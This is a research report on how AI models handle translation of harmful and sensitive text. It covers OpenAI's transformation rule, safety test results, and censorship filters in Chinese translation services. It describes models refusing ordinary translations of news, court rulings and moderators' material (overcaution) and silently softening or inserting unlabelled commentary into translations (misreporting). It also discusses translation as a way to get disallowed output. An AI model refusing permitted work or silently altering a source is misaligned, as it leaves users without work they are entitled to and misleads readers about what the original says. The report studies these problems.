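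Under either explanation, the result matters to a company that runs a translation product, because adding a sentence to the instructions is much cheaper than retraining a model. The company would have to add the sentence itself, since a user who wants hate speech translated has no reason to. It would also need to know how many legitimate texts the check would block. The experiment didn't measure this, because all 94 texts were hateful and a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

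### Why safety training might miss translation

According to Chu and colleagues, safety training focuses on openly harmful requests and on keeping models from revealing dangerous information they learned in training. A translation request looks routine, and the user supplies the harmful material. The researchers read 500 examples from hh-rlhf, a large public dataset that developers use to train models on human preferences, and found none that resembled a translation task. A model trained without examples of refusing to translate a text may not learn to refuse.

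Chu and colleagues support this explanation with another experiment on the hate texts, in which models wrote posts about a fictional character. In the first version the models could use only the supplied text, and in the second they could also draw on their own knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo's harmful response rate was 0.319 higher in the first version than in the second. Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma showed smaller increases, and the two Llama models produced nothing harmful in either version. They conclude that models screen their own knowledge more strictly than material from users.

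Dilution could produce the same result, because posts that contain less of a hateful text are less likely to be hateful, whether or not the model screens anything. The researchers scored how closely each harmful response followed the supplied text, on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo scored 4.96 when it could use only that text and 3.61 when it could add its own knowledge.

An earlier study provides better evidence that training examples matter. *Cross-Task Defense* (2024) added examples of refusing to process malicious documents to the training of two early Llama models. It reports that the models then blocked many such documents, and that training on one task, such as summarising, also affected others. The models blocked only about 30% of malicious documents when asked to correct capitalisation, a much lower share than when asked to translate or summarise. Developers can therefore train a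 model to refuse harmful translations, but the training doesn't work equally well for every task.

The explanation fits the newest models less well. Gemini 3 Pro gave 7.19 harmful responses per graphic violence text but only 0.61 per text in the self-harm instructions category. A system that ignored the content of supplied text would not show such a difference. Google's training or filters evidently respond to some kinds of harm even within an ordinary task, so part of the apparent gap in training may be a decision about which harms justify a refusal.

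Chu and colleagues placed separate content filters in front of the models, but the filters caught less when a document mixed harmful and harmless passages.

### What Llama 3's low rate may cost

Llama 3 had the best score in a test that contained only harmful texts. Chu and colleagues argue that over-refusal couldn't occur in their experiment because none of the texts was legitimate. They acknowledge that it could become a problem if developers trained models to refuse harmful texts more often. Other studies show that related models already refuse text that people have good reason to translate.

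*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on posts by ordinary internet users. When the prompt included translation guidelines, the model refused up to 8% of requests on two collections of posts and at most 4% on two others. The guidelines increased refusals, probably because they told the model to preserve profanity. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that refusals by Llama 3 cause trouble for moderators, who may need hostile messages translated before they can screen them.

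Refusals can prevent a model from reducing harm. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) describes asking GPT-4o-mini to rewrite hateful English posts in milder language. The model refused to rewrite 11.78% of the posts in one collection. When a translation model first translated those posts into Chinese, the refusal rate fell to 1.09%.

Chu and colleagues tested only translation from English into Chinese. If models react less strongly to hateful text in Chinese than in English, the same nine models might translate more of it from Chinese into English. The drop from 11.78% to 1.09% comes from a different task and a single model, so it is a reason to test this but not enough to predict the outcome.

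### Dangerous instructions are mostly missing

Chu and colleagues illustrate their argument with a request to translate detailed instructions for building a nuclear bomb, but their test set has no category for instructions for making weapons, chemical or biological agents, or malicious software. Of the 1,357 texts, 580 concern self-harm, 257 are hate speech, 220 are sexual, 201 are violent and 99 are harassment.

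In September 2024, OpenAI added two categories for advice on wrongdoing to its classifier, one of them for violent wrongdoing. The study uses neither. Its closest material to practical instructions is a group of 225 texts that encourage self-harm or explain how to commit it, which is one of the classifier's weaker categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a score of 0.673 for this category, compared with 0.950 for sexual content. The score measures how well the classifier finds harmful texts without flagging harmless ones, and 1 is perfect.

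The source of the texts also limits the conclusions. A small model such as CatMacaroni can write convincing insults and threats, but it is unlikely to be reliable on specialised chemistry or biology. Even if the researchers had included those subjects, its answers might have been too vague or inaccurate to show how a chat model handles instructions that would work.

The nearest evidence on technical material comes from computer code. *RMCBench* (2024) tested whether language models would help with malicious programs. On average, the models refused 40.36% of requests that described the program in words, but 11.52% of requests that supplied malicious code to complete or translate into another programming language. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in that test refused none of the code translation requests. The models were more willing to rework harmful material than to write it from a description,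 which resembles the pattern Chu and colleagues describe. But these models are now old, and results for programming languages may not apply to human languages.

No one appears to have published a test of whether current models will translate dangerous technical instructions between human languages. The rate of 0.512 is a poor guide to what such a test would find. Models might refuse weapons instructions more often than graphic violence, because developers have a stronger reason to guard against them. Models might also miss some dangerous instructions, because a technical procedure can be dangerous without containing violent or hateful words.

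## OpenAI's rule on translating what users supply

OpenAI has published a rule on when its models should translate harmful text. Under this rule, many of the translations that Chu and colleagues counted as failures would be correct. The rule is part of the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave in ChatGPT and in other companies' software. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft on 8 May 2024. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet the Spec.

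### What a model may translate

In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) sorts the content that its models should not freely produce into three classes.

| Class | Examples | May the model write it? | May the model translate a copy the user supplies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never | No |
| Restricted | Step-by-step instructions for weapons or drugs, private personal data, political messages designed to manipulate a particular group | No, even for research or history | Yes |
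| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore, extremist and hateful material | Only in suitable contexts, such as news or education | Yes |

OpenAI says that, for restricted and sensitive material, a model should comply with "limited requests" to transform text that the user has provided, "even if the resulting output would ordinarily be disallowed". These requests include translating, paraphrasing, summarising, encoding and improving grammar. The user has to supply the text itself, because the model may not use a title or web address to find disallowed content.

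The model must also "only output material drawn from the user's own input". It may not fill gaps in harmful instructions, correct them or make them clearer. This is awkward for translation, because a human translator would normally correct an obvious misprint in a quantity or point it out. Every translation also involves some inference. For example, a Japanese sentence can leave out its subject, but the English version usually needs one. OpenAI does not explain how to distinguish translating from clarifying.

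OpenAI illustrates the rule with two requests. In the first, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal locally and where to get it. The model should simply translate the question, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. In the second, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, which the model should produce.

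According to OpenAI's 2026 account, the examples in the Model Spec often show hard requests near an important boundary. The cannabis question is easy, because it contains no instructions and a tourist might well ask it. OpenAI gives no example involving a bomb manual or a recruitment leaflet, the cases where readers would most need one.

A separate clause covers attempts to get around a restriction by switching languages. If a model may not give bomb-making instructions in English, it may not give them in Finnish either. The exception for translation therefore applies to text the user supplies, whoever wrote it, so a user could have an uncensored model such as CatMacaroni write something harmful and then paste it into ChatGPT for translation.

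The exception also leaves OpenAI's other rules in force. One of them requires models to refuse otherwise acceptable help when a user reveals an illicit purpose. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should do the calculation if the user merely asks for it, but refuse if the user wants to know how much explosive to buy.

### What has changed since February 2025

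OpenAI (2025) had published the rule in nearly the same words on 12 February. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, describes the rule as allowing the transformation of restricted content but not prohibited content.

The Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority so that a model can decide which one to follow when two conflict. In February the transformation rule was at the "Platform" level, which had the same authority as OpenAI's system messages. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed this level "Root" in September 2025 and placed it above system messages, so OpenAI's own system messages can no longer override the rule. The company can still block requests or monitor accounts with software outside the model.

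The rule's new rank makes it unclear whether a company that builds a translation product on OpenAI's models can instruct the model to check each text for hate speech and refuse to translate any it finds. Read literally, the Model Spec doesn't allow this, because customers can't override a root-level rule and this one requires the model to comply with translation requests. But OpenAI also describes root-level rules as mostly prohibitions and promises developers broad latitude, including over restrictions on their own users. The model would probably be right to follow the company's stricter instruction, though the wording leaves room for doubt.

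OpenAI has also changed how it wants models to refuse. In February, its recommended answer to a request for a pamphlet recruiting for the Islamic State was a one-line apology. By October, it was a refusal and an offer to explain how such pamphlets work and how communities counter them. This is more helpful in a conversation, but a substitute that wasn't clearly labelled would be risky in a translator, because a reader who asked for a translation could mistake a milder summary for the original.

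The release notes list two later updates. The December 2025 update added principles for users under 18. The 18 August 2026 update covered, among other topics, teenagers' relationships with chat assistants, false premises and models' descriptions of their own capabilities. Neither entry mentions the transformation rule, but both updates included small edits that the notes do not list individually.

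### Does translation add harm?

OpenAI mainly argues that if the user already has access to content, "the incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal". It adds that many other tools can translate, encode or spell-check text without advanced AI, and that there are legitimate reasons to transform sensitive material, such as content moderation.

The argument about access holds only for a user who can read the original. Someone who has a Russian bomb manual but can't read Russian gets the instructions from the translation. A request for a translation into the user's own language is some evidence that they can't read the source. OpenAI groups translation with encoding and spell-checking, but neither of those would help someone who doesn't know the language.

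For such users, the case for the rule depends on whether other tools are available. The case is strong for common languages, because if ChatGPT refused to translate a Russian leaflet, the user could get a usable version from a dedicated translation engine within a minute.

It is weaker where chat models translate much better than the alternatives, as Gemini did with Tekgürler's Ottoman memoir. Accuracy also matters more for a chemical procedure, which may not work if one quantity is wrong, than for a slogan, which can be hateful even in a clumsy translation. A chat model is therefore most likely to add harm when the text is technical and other tools handle the language badly.

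Every provider can also make this argument by pointing to the others. Each would be correct that its own refusal achieves little, even if more would be achieved if they all refused. Even then, the effect would be limited, because people can download and run open translation models without any provider's permission.

OpenAI's argument about access has a different gap when the text is propaganda, because it covers only the user. A propagandist who writes in Russian already knows what the text means and wants the translation for other people. In one Model Spec example, a user asks for social media posts that will stir anti-government feeling among 18- to 25-year-olds in Great Britain by emphasising their economic anxieties, and the model should refuse. Yet OpenAI classes such targeted manipulation as restricted content, which a model may translate. If the user pasted the same posts in Russian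 and asked for English, the wording of the rule would favour translating them.

The model could not adapt the posts for their audience, for example by adding a complaint about rents in Manchester, because that would be new disallowed material. This limit matters little to someone who wrote the posts for British readers and needs only an English translation.

OpenAI leaves much of this kind of harm to its usage policies and to monitoring. In 2024 it distinguished human misuse from AI misbehaviour, with the example of a shopkeeper asking about common shoplifting methods. A thief could misuse the answer, but the company would treat that as grounds for action against the account, not as the model's mistake. The same reasoning suits propaganda fairly well, because a single request to translate a political post looks the same whoever sends it, while thousands of similar requests from one account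 may reveal misuse. This approach works only if the provider can see the traffic and reviews it.

### A weapons manual in a foreign language

A user might paste several pages of a manual for making a conventional explosive and ask for an English translation without giving a reason. The user could be clearing old munitions, cataloguing an archive or planning an attack. The instructions are restricted content, but the user has supplied them, so the model should translate them under the transformation rule. OpenAI also instructs models not to ask about a user's intentions to decide whether to refuse.

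Small changes to the request would change the answer.

| Request | What OpenAI's rules imply |
|---|---|
| The user gives only the manual's title | Do not find and translate it |
| One quantity is illegible | Translate the rest and leave the gap |
| The user also asks for corrections to a faulty step | Do not correct it |
| The user mentions wanting to build the device | Refuse |

Two people who submit the same manual can therefore get different answers if one of them says they plan to use it in an attack. The rule is a weak safeguard against anyone who knows about it, but it stops the model from helping users who disclose such a plan.

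The exception for translation is harder to apply to a manual for a biological weapon. OpenAI lists steps for making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among its information hazards, which are restricted content, so the exception, read literally, covers them too. But one of the company's "red-line principles" is that people should never use its models to facilitate the creation of biological or nuclear weapons, and translating a working procedure for someone who can't read the original could do that.

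Several parts of the Model Spec support refusal here. The exception covers only "limited requests", and OpenAI tells models to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. In its 2026 account, OpenAI adds that the document's preamble, which includes the goal of preventing serious harm, should help resolve ambiguity. OpenAI probably intends models to refuse. It could remove the doubt by classing instructions for weapons of mass destruction as prohibited content. It currently limits that category to sexual content involving minors, in order to "maximize freedom" for users.

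That change would hurt historians, inspectors and investigators, some of whom have good reason to read such documents. The harm seems acceptable for a narrow group of texts that could help someone kill thousands of people. Extending the ban to every manual that mentions explosives would be much harder to justify.

### A journalist and an extremist statement

Suppose an armed group issues a statement claiming responsibility for a bombing and threatening another, and a journalist pastes it into ChatGPT and asks for an English translation. Extremist material is sensitive content, so the transformation rule allows the translation. OpenAI's rule on extremism also permits factual discussion of such material in news reporting.

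The journalist needs a faithful translation. If the model turned "we will strike again" into "we may respond", readers would get a false account of the threat. Inserting a condemnation would also mislead readers, who might attribute it to the group.

The October version of the Model Spec contains an example that a model could wrongly apply to translation. A user asks for an example of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and an explanation of why it is harmful. The model may quote a 1930s antisemitic leaflet, but it must identify the quotation as propaganda and explain what is wrong with it. That requirement makes sense when the model chooses the quotation. A journalist who wants a statement translated for an article has already chosen the text and will supply the context, so the model can translate it without comment.

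A supporter of the group could paste in the same statement and receive the same translation. If the supporter said it was for recruitment, the model should refuse, because OpenAI forbids content that aids violent extremist agendas. Otherwise, the model has no good way to tell the two users apart.

The rule is easier to defend for the supporter's statement than for the weapons manual. The statement does most of its harm when somebody distributes it, and the platforms that carry it have another chance to act. The supporter could also get an adequate translation from almost any engine. With the manual, the harm may begin as soon as the user understands the instructions, and platforms may have no later chance to intervene.

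### One translation, different verdicts

Other developers' published standards differ on how to treat the same translation. Meta's principle of faithful translation has no exception for a user who reveals a harmful purpose, though an engine that receives only sentences would rarely have that information. Google's model card for TranslateGemma doesn't specify whether a faithful translation of a hateful post is a violation. Google's cloud customers can set Gemini's filters differently, so a translation that reaches one company's users may be blocked for another's.

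The table below applies three of these standards to a hateful post that a user pastes in for translation, without revealing any harmful purpose.

| What the system does | OpenAI's transformation rule | Chu and colleagues' test | Meta's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates it faithfully | Correct | Failure | Correct |
| Refuses | Violation | Success | No translation, so the engine has failed at its task |
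| Softens it | Not what the user asked for | Success if the result is no longer harmful | Error, called deleted toxicity |
| Adds a slur | Violation | Failure | Error, called added toxicity |

A refusal that looks safe in Chu and colleagues' results can therefore be an error under OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the part of the Model Spec containing the transformation rule is meant to cover every reason for a model to refuse. If none of those reasons applies, the model should not refuse to translate a post just because it is hateful.

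However, OpenAI's rule would not allow everything the study tested. Extending a hateful text, another of the nine tasks, adds new disallowed material, and a plan for spreading such a text goes beyond reworking the user's own words. On those tasks, the same responses would often count as failures under both the study's criteria and OpenAI's rule.

The rule would not excuse every translation either. It would generally allow models to translate the texts that contain hate speech, violence or harassment, but the sexual texts only if they did not involve minors. The texts about self-harm, the largest group, are difficult to classify. OpenAI forbids models to encourage or enable self-harm, and the transformation exception does not override this ban because it is separate from the rules on restricted and sensitive content. A parent who wants to understand a message urging their child to self-harm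 should surely get a translation, but a person at risk who asks for a translation of instructions should not. The study's one-sentence prompt gave the models no way to tell these two users apart.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test of whether models follow the Model Spec, which uses 596 prompts to cover 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response using the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance would mean in that case. It scores each response five times from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

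The test averages fewer than three prompts per point, most of them everyday requests and none designed to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe give no separate result for transformation requests. Newer models' better overall scores therefore don't explain why GPT-5.2 produced more harmful output than GPT-4 Turbo in Chu and colleagues' study. GPT-5.2 may have followed OpenAI's rule more closely, or its safeguards may have been weaker.

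## News articles that language models refused or rewrote

The GDELT Project monitors news media around the world and uses machine translation to make coverage in 65 languages searchable in English. When it tried language models on ordinary news, the models sometimes refused, softened the wording or added condemnations. Its founder, Kalev Leetaru, described the trials on the project's blog.

### What the GDELT Project saw in 2023

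According to *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, models routinely declined to translate mainstream news articles on the grounds that the stories conflicted with their developers' values. Older translation engines attempt every text, even when the result is nearly gibberish.

The models also changed the tone of articles they did translate. Some changes were small, such as "US President Biden" for "Biden", or "President Biden's economic policies" for "Bidenomics". A human translator might make the second change to help foreign readers, but an analyst who measures tone could mistake an attack on Biden for a neutral or even favourable text. At the other extreme, models rewrote Kremlin statements to praise the Ukrainian government and condemn Putin.

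Models also added their own comments, usually in the text itself and without a label. In Leetaru's example, a Russian government statement says that "Russia will remain in Ukraine until it has removed all of the Nazis." The translation adds a sentence calling this a false statement used to justify an unprovoked invasion. Leetaru writes that a model "might" produce this, so the example may be an illustration rather than an actual output.

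The added sentence is defensible as commentary, but the translation attributes it to the Russian government. An analyst who reads only English could conclude that Moscow had admitted lying about its reasons for the war. Search software would also file the words "unprovoked invasion" under a Russian official's name. Somebody would then have to check the Russian text to find out that no official had said this. If the model had refused to translate, the analyst would at least have gone to the original straight away.

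The post is undated, but it follows the project's August 2023 posts, so Leetaru probably wrote it at the end of that month or in September. Both the post and a follow-up a day later, *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, describe observations without giving rates. The follow-up reports that models blocked some subjects far more often than others. Its examples include Islam and other non-Western religions, indigenous peoples, women's and LGBTQ+ issues, and discrimination.

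Later research on a different task makes this plausible. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* compared how often models refused to rewrite hateful posts in milder language, using three collections of posts. The model Mixtral refused 3.7% of requests in one collection and 32.5% in another, which contains many more names of social groups. The researchers think those names probably led models to overestimate the harm, although the collections differ in other ways too. News about discrimination has to name the groups concerned, so models could overestimate its harm too.

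The project published one count, in *More Experiments With LLM Translation*. It tested PaLM, Google's language model before Gemini, on two paragraphs of Chinese news about a child who cut off a customer's hair in a beauty salon. PaLM blocked the passage in six of eleven attempts, while ChatGPT translated it in all five attempts shown. Eleven attempts at one passage can't establish how often PaLM blocked news in general, but they show that the same request could fail once and succeed the next time. PaLM returned only a notice that it had blocked the text, with no category of harm, so the user couldn't tell why.

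Providers can also change what they block while an analyst is using the system. *How LLM Guardrails Often Prove Fatal To Breaking & Major Story News Analysis*, a later GDELT Project post about summaries, describes major commercial models that would not summarise any news about Gaza. OpenAI relaxed its restrictions after intense public interest.

### How often models refuse

Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (2025) report the first usable refusal rates for translation in *MultiSlav*, although they were not studying refusals. They built dedicated engines for Slavic languages and compared them with existing systems, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 as they stood in March 2024. The test set was FLORES-101, a predecessor of the formal prose collection that Meta used. Each system translated the set's 997 sentences in 20 combinations of source and target language, for a total of 19,940 translations.

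GPT-3.5 returned 109 empty translations (0.55%) and PaLM 2 returned 23 (0.12%). Kot and colleagues read all the untranslated sentences and found that they touched on racial stereotypes, sex, killing, drugs or explosives. Google Translate skipped no sentences, and its average quality score was within 0.2 points of PaLM 2's, with both above 90.

A content filter blocked the translation of "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" from English into Czech, but not into Polish. A filter that checks the output processes different words in each language and may score them differently. If the researchers made only one attempt per language, chance could also explain the difference, as PaLM's results with the hair-salon story suggest.

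A small share of missing sentences can affect many articles. If every sentence had an independent 0.55% chance of coming back empty, the share of 30-sentence articles with at least one gap would be

1 − (1 − 0.0055)³⁰ ≈ 15%

At PaLM 2's rate, about 3.5% of articles would lose at least one sentence. In practice, the gaps would cluster in articles about violence or drugs, so fewer articles would be affected and some of those would lose several sentences.

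Both models are long out of date. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, June 2026) is a better guide to current models. The study is connected with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations between the country's official languages. The researchers tested five open models on public criminal rulings. They started with 648 passages that contained obscene, sexual or violent words, had three language models compare them in pairs for severity, and kept the 100 most severe. Of these, 89 concerned sexual content or minors and 11 concerned physical violence.

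Each passage appeared in German, French, Italian and English, and every request was made three times, so each model received 7,200 translation requests in total. A panel of three other language models judged whether the model had refused and whether it had added a warning or caveat to the translation.

| Model | Refused | Added a warning or caveat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 7.0% | 0.0% |
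| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These results come from some of the hardest material a court handles, and Wuhrmann and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates for routine work. They add that refusals and warnings are expected for such content outside criminal law. Still, three of the five models almost never refused, so refusals are avoidable even with this material.

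Refusal rates again varied greatly by language, with Llama refusing 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of those into German. Refusals were also more likely when the instruction was in the language of the source text, with odds about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS. A clerk who wants a German ruling translated into French is therefore more likely to be refused when asking in German than in French. About a quarter of the variation in outcomes came from chance, so repeating a request sometimes helps, as it did with Tekgürler's Ottoman memoir.

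### Comments inside the translation

The warnings in the Swiss test are the closest measured equivalent of the comments Leetaru complained about. They were most common in English, where Gemma 4 added one to 41.2% of its translations. Wuhrmann and colleagues object that court staff may see such a warning as an attempt to influence their view of the case. In one printed example, Gemma 4 was asked for an English summary and began by calling the events "horrific", though the German passage uses the grammatical form for reported speech, which leaves open whether the events happened as described.

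A warning at the beginning or end of a translation is much easier to recognise than a sentence added to the middle of a politician's speech. No one appears to have measured how often current models insert corrections of false claims into translations, so it is unknown whether GDELT's example would still occur.

Language models also add text to translations for reasons other than safety training. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) examined these additions in commercial translation. Some explained the model's own choices, some were risky inventions, and others were explanations that a human translator might also add for the new audience. Suppressing every addition would remove these useful explanations too. That would be worthwhile for an analyst of political speech, but a tourist reading a menu might prefer to keep the explanations.

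*Prompting LLMs* (2025), a study of controlling the length of translations, added "output translation only" to its prompts and found substantially less extra text around the translation. The Swiss prompts contained no such instruction, so some of the warnings might have been easy to avoid. The study dealt with explanations of the translation, not political comment, so it does not show whether the instruction would also stop a model from correcting the Kremlin.

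### Softened insults and altered politics

Softening is harder to count than refusal. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to score whether the models had sanitised the court passages, but dropped the measure because their three judges did not agree consistently. Most of the other evidence comes from small samples or from related tasks.

*Lost – or Filtered – in Translation* (2026), a talk given in Tilburg in July, compared how Google Translate and successive versions of Gemini translated hate speech in English film subtitles into Italian. Google Translate did not soften the hate speech, early versions of Gemini deflected or neutralised it, and the latest versions refused to translate it. The comparison is qualitative and covers one language pair, so it doesn't establish how often Gemini refuses. Gemini 3 Pro translated most of the harmful texts in Chu and colleagues' test.

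Google Translate can soften insults. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) gives the example of the Latin American insult *pendejo*, which was translated as "fool" when a stronger word was needed. Ambiguous translation contributed to about 20% of the hate speech detector's 126 errors on Spanish tweets, or roughly 25.

Translation can also flatten style in general. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) scored texts from 0 to 1 for qualities such as politeness. Native speakers' writing included very polite and very rude texts, whereas translations clustered near the middle. The English originals may have been more neutral, which would explain part of the difference. Standard translation quality scores correlated weakly or negatively with how well the style survived, so a company that chooses a translator by its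 quality score could miss the problem.

Missing equivalents can't explain all softening, because it also occurs within a single language. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase sentences that contained slurs and taboo words, without telling it to tone them down. The model made them milder anyway and occasionally refused. Its training is the most likely cause and could also affect its translations.

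Softening a literary text in translation can remove part of the author's argument. *Human, ChatGPT and DeepSeek Translation of Arabic Taboo Expressions* compares translations of only 20 expressions, all from *Woman at Point Zero*, a novel about violence against women by the Egyptian feminist Nawal El Saadawi. ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek tended to weaken or neutralise the expressions or get their meaning wrong, while the published human translation kept more of their force.

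*A comparison of Disney+ subtitles and ChatGPT-generated Indonesian translations* found the opposite. ChatGPT usually translated swear words in two films as swear words, whereas the professional subtitles most often deleted them. Human translators also soften offensive language, sometimes because their client or audience expects it. These studies don't support a general claim that language models soften it more than human translators do.

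Changing one political term can change which side of a conflict a text seems to favour. *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) tested terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria", an Israeli name for the West Bank. ChatGPT-4 moderated texts in a left-leaning direction when translating from Hebrew into English and showed a right-leaning bias when translating from English into Hebrew. It may have moved each text towards the usual vocabulary of the target language. If so, the cause would be ordinary training data rather than a company's political values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, which like ChatGPT-4 are now old models, stayed closer to the source.

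*We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, September 2026), a more recent and much larger study, asked eight models to translate recipes. The prompts deliberately left the target language unspecified and contained a loaded word such as "aggressor", "enemy", "neighbour" or "coloniser". Across 17 languages and 15,680 responses, the models tended to resolve the ambiguity themselves instead of asking what the user meant, and their behaviour changed with the choice of word. The study did not test softening, since recipes contain no threats, but it shows that a model can make a political judgement during a translation without telling the user.

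Uneven translation quality can also put some politicians at a disadvantage, because a poor translation can make a speaker sound less coherent than they were. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that language models translated European Parliament speeches by the large parties of left and right better than those by outsiders, such as the European United Left and members without a group. The parties talk about different subjects, which may explain part of the gap.

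None of these studies gives a rate for softened threats.

### Who bears the cost

Refusals distort news research because models refuse articles on some subjects more often than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles concern discrimination, and a model refuses 20% of those but only 1% of the rest. The researcher receives 80 articles about discrimination and 891 others, so the subject's share appears to be 8.2% instead of 10%. If the provider later relaxes the filter, coverage of discrimination will seem to rise by about a fifth, although the press has not changed its coverage. A researcher can correct for this only if the system reports what it refused.

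Fine-tuning can partly help moderators, who need hostile text translated intact. *Translate, then Detect* found that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on translation examples lowered its refusal rate in every language tested. People checked a sample of texts that the original model had apparently refused, and the fine-tuned version had translated all of them. A provider can therefore reduce refusals without returning to an older type of engine. Refusal isn't the only obstacle, because translation may also lose implied hostility. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) warned of this even though its method aimed to preserve abusive expressions in Singapore's colloquial English and included human review.

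The harm from a refused or altered translation depends heavily on whether the user can notice the failure and has an alternative. Swiss court staff already know the languages they work in, so a refusal wastes their time and an added warning annoys them. A journalist can usually try another service or call an interpreter. A refugee who needs to translate a threatening letter or an account of torture may have neither the money for an interpreter nor the language skills to spot a missing sentence. The passages most likely to trigger a filter may also be the evidence an asylum claim depends on. No study here measures how often refugees encounter these failures, but errors could do the most damage in their cases.

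Refusing to translate a published news article prevents very little harm because the article is already public. None of these studies measured any harm that a refusal prevented. On present evidence, blocking ordinary reporting on violence or discrimination has real drawbacks and no demonstrated benefit.

Silent changes are harder to defend than refusals, even when the motive is good. A reader who knows little about Ukraine might benefit from learning that a Kremlin claim is false. A note outside the translation, clearly labelled as added by the software, would give that reader the same information, and an analyst could ignore it.

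## Keyword filters in China's translation services

The language models that Leetaru and the Swiss researchers tested refused text because of safety training or filters that score text for harm. Translation services in China use a cruder method to block political text. A program looks for forbidden words and withholds some or all of the translation if it finds any, even when the engine could translate the text.

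The main evidence comes from *Lost in Translation* (2024), by Samuel Ruo, Jeffrey Knockel and Zoë Reichert. They tested the services of four Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Youdao) and the version of Microsoft's Bing translator available in China. Knockel was then at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates censorship and surveillance.

The five services had 11,634 censorship rules in total, according to Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet blocking. Lantern used a language model to summarise the study and advises readers to review the summary before relying on it. An article from OTTIAQ, Quebec's professional order of translators, gives a rounder figure of 10,000 and likewise reports that all but one of the services filtered without telling the user.

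In a random sample of 286 rules, the vast majority concerned dissidents, Communist Party leaders, Tiananmen Square, the banned religious movement Falun Gong or criticism of the government, and only one concerned erotic content. If the sample is representative, erotic content probably accounts for less than 2% of the rules. Ruo and colleagues concluded that the censors either hadn't expected an audit or no longer cared about hiding their political purpose. Alternatively, the test may have found few rules against erotica because its texts contained little of it, and a test can uncover only the rules that its texts trigger.

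### How researchers find a secret rule

The companies keep their rules secret, so researchers infer them by submitting text, looking for missing translations and working out which words were responsible. The rules they find depend on the text they submit. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), which found over 60,000 rules on eight search platforms in China, used people's names, content already known to be sensitive, and news articles.

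Researchers can find a forbidden term by repeated halving, which takes far fewer requests than deleting one character at a time. Suppose a service returns nothing for a Chinese article of 1,000 characters. The researcher submits the first 500, then the first 250 if the service blocks those or the first 750 if it translates them. About ten requests (2¹⁰ is 1,024) are enough to find the shortest opening of the article that the service blocks. The last character of that opening must complete a forbidden term, and trimming the text from the other end shows where the term begins.

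Some rules apply only when several terms occur in the same text. For example, a service might translate an article that contains only "square" or only "tank" but block one that contains both. After finding one term, the researcher has to include it in every test while searching for the others. Knockel and Ruohan Xiong proposed an efficient method for finding such combinations in 2019.

Tencent enforced 4–5% of its rules inconsistently, which makes this kind of search harder. Ruo and colleagues suspected that its servers held different versions of the list or that the company changed the list rapidly. Either way, Tencent might withhold a translation on a user's first attempt and provide it on the second.

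The total of 11,634 is a rough measure. It leaves out any rule that the test texts didn't trigger, and it may include thousands of "rules" that nobody wrote. Youdao accounts for at least 9,414 of the total. One of its triggers combines six copies of the character 螺 ("snail"), three other characters and the letter D, which no human censor would have a reason to ban. Ruo and colleagues took such strings as evidence that Youdao also uses a trained classifier. If it does, a method designed to find keywords will report whichever fragments happen to push the classifier's score past its threshold.

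### What the services scan and what the user sees

A filter can scan the text that the user submits, the finished translation or both.

| Service | What the filter scans | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Input only | A notice: "Query csi check not pass" |
| Bing | Input only | No notice, and no translation at all if the text mentions Xi Jinping |
| Baidu | Input and output, with the same rules | Missing text and no notice |
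| Tencent | Input and output, with the same rules | Missing text and no notice, or no translation at all for Xi's name |
| Youdao | Input and output, with different rules | Missing text and no notice |

Alibaba's and Bing's filters scan only the input, which leaves a large gap because most of the forbidden terms are in Chinese. When someone translates an English article about a dissident into Chinese, these filters check the English text, to which few of their rules apply. The dissident's Chinese name appears only in the output, where Baidu's and Tencent's filters could find it. People translating into Chinese therefore encounter less censorship on Alibaba or Bing than on the other three services.

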